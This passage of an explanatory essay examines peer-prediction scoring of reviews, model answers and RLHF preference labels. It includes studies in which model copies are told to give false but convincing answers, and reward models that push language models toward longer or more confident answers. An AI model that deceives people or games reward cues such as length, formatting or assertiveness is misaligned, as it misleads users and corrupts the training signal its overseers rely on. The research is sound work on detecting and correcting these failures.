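Lu and colleagues' remedy is to give the model a synopsis of the item, such as the paper's abstract, before it predicts anything. With the synopsis in both terms, the score becomes

score = log P(B given A and the synopsis) − log P(B given the synopsis)

The abstract makes it likely that B will mention a laundry-folding robot, so a review gets no credit for mentioning one too. Lu and colleagues took the idea from Kong and Schoenebeck's layered payment, but in their version the designer supplies the low-effort layer.

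The synopsis doesn't remove shared wording or layout, so Lu and colleagues also have a language model rewrite every review before scoring. The result is a list of short lines that begin with "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests" and leave out details of the paper's content. In the robot example, the two steps have the following effect:

| Pair of reviewers | Plain score | With the abstract | With the abstract and rewriting |
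|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 8.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| One careful, one using the chatbot | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both using the chatbot | 9.9 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

A reviewer with a careful peer now has a much stronger reason to read the paper, because a chatbot review scores zero instead of almost three-quarters of what a careful review scores. But two chatbot users still score as high as two careful reviewers, because their stock complaint remains after the rewriting and looks like a shared judgement.

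Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the payments are large enough and the model predicts reviews accurately, but they don't show that it pays more than other equilibria. The score they analyse leaves out the second term, log P(B), because reviewer A can't influence it. The omission doesn't affect A's choice of what to write when the peer's review is fixed, but it matters when comparing whole groups. Long texts have very low probability, so without the subtraction a group that wrote only "Good paper" would score far higher than a group that wrote detailed reviews.

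The comparison of scores with and without a synopsis assumes that the synopsis contains everything a low-effort reviewer knows. That assumption fails for a reviewer who reads the abstract and also glances at the figures. If two such reviewers both mention an eye-catching chart, the abstract doesn't explain their agreement.

### Human reviews against GPT reviews

To test the scores, Lu and colleagues took reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020, when they could assume that people had written them. They scored one human review against another of the same paper, then replaced the first with a review that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written from the full paper. They did this 500 times for each combination, using the open model Llama 2 to calculate the probabilities. The table gives the average fall in the score, divided by the standard deviation of the falls:

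| Text scored | Replacement written by | Fall without the abstract | Fall with the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten reviews | GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Rewritten reviews | GPT-4 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Original reviews | GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Original reviews | GPT-4 | −0.02 | 0.55 |

Without the abstract or the rewriting, GPT-4's reviews scored as well as human ones. Each step helped separate the two, and with both, the human review would score higher than GPT-4's in about 64% of comparisons, if the differences follow a bell curve. That may be enough to give reviewers an incentive over many papers, but it's weak evidence about any one review.

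The original reviews appear to do better than the rewritten ones once the model has the abstract (0.55 against 0.36). Lu and colleagues think this is partly an effect of style. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write like each other and unlike human reviewers, and on the original text their scores fell by almost the same amount, although GPT-4's reviews are better. A human always wrote the peer's review, so sounding human raised a review's score. If most reviewers used GPT-4, the same effect would presumably favour GPT-4's style.

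When Lu and colleagues replaced a review with one of a completely different paper, the score fell by 55.4 on the original text and by 20.8 on the rewritten text. Rewriting therefore removed more than 60% of the score a review gets for being about the right paper, although some of that loss is because the rewritten reviews are shorter.

Many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, so Lu and colleagues also tried a method that works without them. GPT-4 rates, from −3 to 3, how strongly one review supports or contradicts each judgement in the other, and the score is the sum of these ratings. On the conference reviews, this method was less sensitive to lost information than the one using token probabilities.

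### Padding and rephrasing

The usual way to score text automatically is to ask a language model how good it is. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues compared this kind of judge with two scores based on probabilities. GEM applies the formula at the start of this section to rewritten reviews, and GEM-S adds the abstract to both terms.

They took human reviews of 300 ICLR 2023 papers, changed one review per paper and left the peers' reviews alone. For padding, they added fixed, meaningless sentences to every section. The table shows how far each change moved the average score, in standard deviations. GPT-4o rewrote the reviews for the GEM and GEM-S columns, and Llama 3.2 rewrote them for the last column.

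| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S | GEM-S, Llama rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rephrases it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 rephrases it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.16 |
| Padding | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.55 |
| Replaced by a model's review of the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 | −0.33 |

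Padding and rephrasing raised the judge's scores only slightly. The judge's worst failure was that it preferred, by 0.72 standard deviations, reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract. GEM-S lowered the scores of those reviews by 0.57, about three times as much as GEM did, which is good evidence that including the abstract in the prompt works as intended.

GEM-S's resistance to padding seems to depend mainly on which model does the rewriting. When Llama did it, padding raised GEM-S by as much as it raised the judge's score, and rephrasing by Llama raised it by more. Presumably GPT-4o deleted the meaningless sentences and Llama kept some trace of them. Scores for the original text could have shown whether this is right, but the three figures printed for padding and rephrasing are the same as those for the three ways of removing information, which looks like a copying error.

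An instructor graded about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with those grades, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM, so a designer who isn't worried about manipulation might still choose the judge.

All these tests change one review and leave its peers the same. They show that a reviewer gains nothing by being the only one to pad, at least when GPT-4o does the rewriting, but they don't test what happens if two reviewers add the same padding.

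### How much the choice of synopsis matters

Xu and colleagues also had 20 language models review the 2023 papers and scored each model's reviews against human ones. They did this without a synopsis, with the abstract, and with the abstract plus a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors mention themselves. Averaging the published scores over the 20 models gives:

| Model that calculates the probabilities | No synopsis | Abstract | Abstract and authors' own points |
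|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 19.3 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 48.1 | 18.4 | 13.0 |

The abstract removes a little over 60% of the score with either model. The longer synopsis removes 88% with the larger model and 73% with the smaller one.

The choice of synopsis also changes who scores highest. Several large models outscored human reviewers when the prompt contained no synopsis or only the abstract, but human reviewers came first when it included the authors' own points. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models list the contributions and limitations that authors state, while people leave out what a reader of the paper already knows. If so, a designer who used only the abstract would reward reviewers for copying the paper's limitations section.

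The two rows also show that these scores aren't reliable measurements of information. The same reviews score two and a half times as high under the smaller model, although both models rank the reviewers almost identically (a correlation of 0.93 without a synopsis). Ranking is enough for a benchmark or a tournament, but a conference that paid reviewers a fixed rate per point would first have to find out the typical size of its chosen model's scores.

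### Models that answer, and a model that scores them

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the same kind of score to evaluate and train language models. The problem they want to solve is that developers may soon have to judge answers that no person or trusted model can check. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, which they call the expert, scores the answers. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, because it only has to estimate probabilities:

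1. Take one answer as the source, A, and another as the target, B.
2. Have the expert estimate how probable B is with and without A in the prompt.
3. Add log P(B given A) − log P(B) to the score of the model that wrote A.
4. Repeat for every pair of answers and, if there are several experts, for every expert.

For training, they pair the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one and train a model to prefer the first.

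In the main experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Training it next on 120,000 pairs chosen by peer prediction restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size of the model in training. These pairs also worked better than pairs chosen by a 7-billion-parameter judge. However, the answers came from four copies of Llama, and only one of them had instructions to deceive, so truthful answers were in the majority from the start.

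In another test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. The honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models. Qiu and colleagues argue that deception becomes easier to detect as the expert becomes weaker relative to the models it scores, because a weak expert relies more on the source's answer. Their main experiments support this, but the 81% came from an expert larger than the models it scored.

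A deceptive answer isn't the same as a mistaken one, so they also measured how well the scores predict whether an answer is correct:

| Parameters of the scoring model | Correlation of peer prediction with correctness | Correlation of the judge's score with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
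| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that such correlations are always low when one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong. That explains why the correlations are small, but it doesn't explain the negative ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. Average scores rose with average accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80), were unrelated to it in the humanities (0.02) and fell with it in general knowledge (−0.56).

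### What the guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. The impossibility theorems for peer grading seemed to rule out this kind of guarantee. The proof depends on two strong assumptions. All the models, including the expert, share the same correct beliefs about how answers are related, and each model has exactly one private answer, which it can report or distort.

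The second is the familiar one-signal assumption, so the proof doesn't cover models that base their text on something else, such as a phrase in the question or a standard layout. Another theorem allows the models' beliefs to differ if there are many models and experts from the same population and their disagreements are bounded. It shows only that a model gains little by deviating alone, and Qiu and colleagues say collusion needs more research.

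Their experiments don't test coordination on style or length. The closest ones test whether the score only measures similarity to the majority. The same pattern held when the models came from three families, and when there were as many deceptive models as honest ones. But when the expert was Mistral 7B and at least two of the four models were deceptive, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher, but the results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

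The method probably reduces the reward for a constant style, because the expert's prompt includes three earlier answers by the model that wrote B, whether or not it also includes A. If that model always uses bullet points, the expert can predict them from those answers, so another model gains little by using them too. This would not work for a style that changes with the question.

The deceptive models were told to give false but convincing answers. Models that invent falsehoods separately may well choose different ones, which makes their answers poor predictors of each other. Models that share a misconception, however, all give the same wrong answer, so each model's answer predicts the others'.

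### What a shared mistake earns

Suppose four models answer a question with four options. Three share a misconception and choose the same wrong option, while the fourth chooses the right one. The expert can't solve the question, so it gives each option a 25% chance. From experience it expects two models to agree 85% of the time, which leaves 5% for each of the other options. A match scores log(0.85 / 0.25) = 1.2, and a mismatch scores log(0.05 / 0.25) = −1.6. Each mistaken model matches two of its three peers and averages 0.3. The model with the right answer matches none of its peers and averages −1.6, so training on these scores would teach it the misconception.

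How often this happens depends on how correlated the models' errors are, and recent evidence suggests that they are strongly correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark study, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right. A peer prediction score isn't a vote, but it is most likely to penalise the right answer on these questions.

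Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% when it is 0.2.

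Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covers 349 models, describes a Google model and a model from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information links the two. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

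*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides weaker evidence that models from different companies make the same errors. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong option with high confidence, but the numbers are small and some comparisons were not statistically significant.

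Qiu and colleagues point out that a correct answer can sometimes score well against mistaken peers, because of the same asymmetry that the layered payment relies on. If a long answer explains why the wrong option is tempting, the expert may be able to predict that a peer will choose that option. But this requires that the better model can identify the mistake and mentions it in its answer.

### What conditioning removes, and what it leaves

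Conditioning on a synopsis works best against features that the designer can write down in advance, such as a paper's topic, keywords and claims. It does nothing about features outside the synopsis, such as an author's reputation or a chart that every reviewer notices.

Removing the effects of wording, layout and padding requires the rewriting step, which works only as well as the model that does it. A template that everyone uses for every paper should be easier to remove. The designer could measure how much review A helps to predict the same peer's review of a different paper, and subtract that from the score. The template would help equally with both papers, so its effect would cancel out. Lu and colleagues suggest combining their method with multi-task rules but didn't test this.

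A chatbot's stock complaints are harder to handle because they vary from paper to paper. The natural remedy is to include the chatbot's own review in the synopsis, as the conditioned CA payment does with a model's labels. In the robot example, two chatbot users would then earn 0 for their shared complaint, while two careful reviewers would still earn 2.3. As with labels, this works less well if reviewers use a different model or if careful reviewers agree with the chatbot.

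This remedy is less useful when the raters are models. Adding another model's answer to the prompt would remove the reward for mistakes that all the models share, but also for everything they all get right. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the group, such as a trusted check on some of the answers.

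## Preference labels for AI training: length and formatting as shared cues

Human judgement enters the training of language models mostly through comparisons, in which an annotator reads a question and two answers and chooses the better answer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

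Most of these pairs have no known right choice, so agreement between annotators is an obvious measure of their work. But annotators can see which answer is longer, or has more bold text and bullet points, before reading either.

### How often people choose the longer answer

Most of the recent evidence comes from arenas, public websites where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. Always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of votes on one such site, Chatbot Arena, according to an estimate by Findeis and colleagues cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). The same rule matches 57.7% of the choices in PRISM, a dataset about value-laden topics.

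Large differences in length matter more. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers comparisons by users of the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the rest were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the decided comparisons. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of thought.

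*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses other preference data, where the effect is slight. Chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

Formatting has an effect of its own. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. They estimated each feature's effect with the other features and the models' identities held fixed. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same difference in length with 8.3% higher odds. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, these odds correspond to a chance of winning of about 53% for bold text and 52% for length, instead of 50%. Voters evidently did more than glance at the layout, because more varied vocabulary, which they could notice only by reading, was associated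 with 16.8% higher odds.

Annotators also seem to reward confidence. According to research that Lamparth and colleagues review, human raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. Reward models learn the same preference and score an otherwise identical answer higher if it ends with a higher stated confidence.

### How leaderboards adjust for style

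Arenas usually rank models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength and predicts votes from the difference in strength. To adjust for style, they add the differences between the two answers:

probability that A wins = σ(strength of A − strength of B + sum over features of: weight × difference in that feature)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the strengths and weights together, so a model that wins mainly when its answers are longer gets less credit for those wins.

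*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) adjusted Chatbot Arena ratings for style and found that length had a far larger effect than headers, bold text or lists. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller comparison with 795 votes, lists and bold text had larger weights than length. These features tend to occur together, so each one's estimated effect depends on which others the analysis includes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended the adjustment to emotional tone.

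The adjustment can change a ranking drastically. On 27 July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th in the ranking by Compar:IA, which applies it by default.

### How often annotators agree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Agreement was lower in *SocialArena* (2026), where annotators had four possible labels. All three annotators agreed on 39% of items, and exactly two agreed on another 53%. Two annotators therefore matched about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

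People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their first preference had been slight. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, while an annotator who always picked the longer answer would repeat every choice.

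### What agreement would pay

If the two answers appear in random order, the better one is on the left half the time, and so is the longer one. As in the main essay example, the CA payment is therefore the agreement rate minus 0.5. (Voters could still favour one side, but in the Compar:IA data the first-listed model won 49.94% of the votes.)

Suppose careful annotators agree on 70% of pairs and choose the longer answer in 60%. Two careful annotators earn 0.20 each. An annotator who always picks the longer answer matches a careful peer 60% of the time and earns 0.10. If everyone always picks the longer answer, each earns 0.50.

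The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with published rates. It combines the experts' 71.4% agreement with the 57.1% from Chatbot Arena, so the two rates come from different people doing different tasks.

| | Illustration | Published rates |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful annotators | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| One careful, one always picks the longer answer | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Two who always pick the longer answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
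| Share of peers picking by length at which it pays more, if judging is free | 20% | 25% |
| The same, if judging a pair costs 0.03 | 14% | 20% |

On these figures, annotators have a better reason to read than the students in the main essay example, because length predicts people's choices less well than it predicted essay quality. But a group that picked by length would still earn more than twice as much as one that read carefully.

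Raters have more reason to pick by length when questions are subjective. The experts' agreement gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common answers, the CA payment is half of kappa. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, so careful work would earn about 0.25 and 0.17. If the longer answer won 57.1% of the time in both fields, picking by length would start to pay more than careful work once about 30% of peers did it in law and 19% in the arts.

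Averages also hide the pairs on which reading adds least to an annotator's pay. An annotator can see how much longer one answer is before deciding whether to read. If careful annotators choose the longer answer 77% of the time when the gap is around 2,000 tokens, an annotator who picks it without reading earns 0.27 on those pairs, even when every peer reads. That is more than careful work earns on average in either column. Careful annotators may also agree with one another more often than usual on such pairs, but this can't be checked with Scale AI's votes, because each comparison comes from one user's own conversation and only that user voted on it.

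### From labels to longer answers

A reward model learns from the labels much as an arena ranks models. Training adjusts its scores until the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one annotators chose. If its only input were which answer was longer, and annotators chose that one 57.1% of the time, it would give longer answers a bonus of log(0.571 / 0.429) = 0.29.

Training can turn this small bonus into a strong habit. In the standard theory, a fully trained language model writes each answer with a probability proportional to

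its original probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Take two equally good answers that the model was equally likely to write before training. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.29 makes the longer one about 17 times as likely as the shorter one, so the model writes it about 95% of the time.

If a quarter of the annotators stopped reading the answers and picked the longer one, the share of labels favoring the longer answer would rise from 57% to 68%, and the bonus from 0.29 to 0.75. Those annotators' labels would contain no information about quality beyond what can be inferred from length.

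Reward models learn to use length as a cue from human labels. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between the scores of 4,000 answers and their lengths. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on people's choices between answers in the WebGPT dataset, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with length. After a language model was trained against this reward model, its average answer length grew by about a third, from 198 to 261.

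Newer reward models favour length less consistently. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model rewards verbosity, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise it. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model picked the longest of five answers for 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a recent reward model, its answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, although a 256-token limit during training left them little room to grow. Bu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that answers don't grow longer with every model and dataset.

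The experiments therefore support the claim that the labels lead to longer answers, at least for some reward models. None of them varied how annotators were paid, so the claim that paying for agreement would strengthen the bias is an inference from the payments above.

### Filtering annotators by agreement

It is unclear whether any preference-data project pays annotators by peer prediction. The documented examples use other methods. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. It treated the experts' 71.4% as a measure of label reliability and a practical ceiling for models trained on the labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) comes closer to performance pay, with a bonus for annotators who correctly answered questions with known answers.

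A project can create the same incentive without adopting peer prediction. If it stops giving work to annotators who often disagree with their peers, it rewards agreement with future work instead of a bonus. When answers appear in random order, the CA deduction is 0.5 for everyone, so ranking annotators by plain agreement gives the same order as ranking them by CA payment. Such a filter removes annotators who pick by length while most annotators read the answers, but it removes the careful ones once enough annotators pick by length.

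### When the longer answer really is better

Length can be related to an answer's quality, unlike the hash of an essay's title, because a longer answer may include a step that the shorter one leaves out. Lists and headings can likewise make an answer easier to use. Removing everything that length predicts from a payment or a reward model therefore also removes some honest judgement.

The Compar:IA votes show how hard it is to separate the effect of formatting from that of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting matched all seven slightly less well than the raw one, although if formatting were only a bias, removing its effect should have improved the match. None of the differences was statistically clear, and the benchmarks don't measure everything that users want from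 an answer. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between a model's rating and its median answer length was 0.78 before the adjustment and 0.72 after it. The adjustment may be incomplete, or better models may write more.

Even loading time could contain information about quality, though waiting itself benefits nobody. Models that reason at length before answering are slower, and Scale AI found that this reasoning helped on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time could therefore remove some of the credit for better answers.

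Whether a longer answer helps also depends on the question. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a complicated subject may want detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may want one sentence. Bu and colleagues therefore argue that it is a mistake to apply the same length correction to every question.

### Correcting the payment

To apply the conditioned CA payment to length, a project would group the pairs by which side has the longer answer and calculate each deduction from pairs in the same group. In the illustration, careful annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time, so two of them judging different pairs in a group match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Each earns 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18, only slightly less than the original 0.20, while an annotator who always picks the longer answer earns nothing.

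Conditioning reduces the payment for honest work much more when length really matters. Suppose that, for questions that call for detail, careful annotators choose the longer answer 90% of the time and agree on 85% of pairs. The ordinary CA payment would be 0.35. If the project applied the conditioned payment to these questions separately, annotators would earn 0.85 − 0.82 = 0.03, which might not be enough to justify the effort of reading.

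Combining all the questions avoids this but creates another shortcut. If half of the questions call for detail, annotators could choose the longer answer for those and the shorter one for the rest. They would each earn 0.50 by reading only the questions.

As with the layered payment, annotators can still earn money by reporting cues left off the list. If the longer answer has more bold text in 70% of pairs, annotators who always choose the answer with more bold text would each earn 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42, more than twice as much as careful annotators.

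One advantage of correcting the payment is that it doesn't alter the labels. An annotator who honestly prefers the longer answer still has a reason to say so, since a careful peer is more likely than usual to have chosen it too. For the same reason, the correction doesn't remove a sincere taste for long answers among annotators who read everything. The closest evidence is a simulation with preference labels by Zhang and colleagues, who conditioned on a language model's choices instead of on length.

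### Correcting the reward model

Developers have tested corrections to the reward model far more thoroughly. Bu and colleagues compared their own method with two existing ones. The first balances the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data. The second, Odin, learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. Bu and colleagues' method keeps both scores and uses the question to decide how much the length score should count.

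| Reward model | Agreement with human choices | Errors where length matters to people | Errors where it doesn't | Average answer length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 125 |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 228 |

The two existing methods more than doubled the errors on questions where length matters. Part of this increase comes from how Bu and colleagues divided the data, which was by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. A reward model that relies less on length will do worse where people chose the longer answer. The first column avoids this problem, and the adaptive method did best there, though by only one percentage point. With GPT-4o as judge, answers from the model trained with the adaptive method won 37% of comparisons against the uncorrected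 model and lost 28%.

Other methods adjust the scores afterwards. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and score, because a fixed penalty per word assumes the relation is linear. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the length effect from a batch of scored answers and subtracts it, which requires no retraining.

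Lamparth and colleagues tested the second method on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But the method did not remove the length bias among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers that training and selection compare. Within each prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation was now negative for four of the five reward models.

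A correction can also push the language model towards a different cue. In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for every token during training. With the largest penalty, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which reward models already score lower. They trained only four copies at each setting, and the 95% interval for the accuracy estimate is wide, from 29% to 52%. This resembles the payment problem, in which annotators who can no longer profit from length can turn to bold text.

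Correcting the reward model also cannot recover judgements that annotators never made. If a quarter of annotators chose only by length, their labels contain nothing useful once the effect of length is removed from the reward model.

### Changing the labelling task

A project could instead give annotators fewer cues, for example by showing both answers as plain text and pairing answers of similar length. It would then no longer pay them for picking by length, even without conditioning, but they could no longer report that a table is clearer than a paragraph or that a question needs a longer answer.

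Scale AI's comparisons give an indirect indication of how much this would change. Some of the models, such as o3, didn't consistently format their answers, and adjusting for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. But the adjustment was statistical, and users might have judged the answers differently if all of them had been plain text.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* applies a similar idea to the reward model's training data. It adds pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. The reward model became less biased towards length, and the language model trained with it wrote more concise answers. This is good evidence for using such pairs in training, but it doesn't show how human annotators would respond to them.

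Getting annotators to engage with the answers for longer might also help. In the Compar:IA data, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. Users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have cared less about formatting from the start. Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed. Running it with two groups of annotators, one on flat pay and one paid for agreement, would also test whether paying for agreement makes them rely more on length and formatting.
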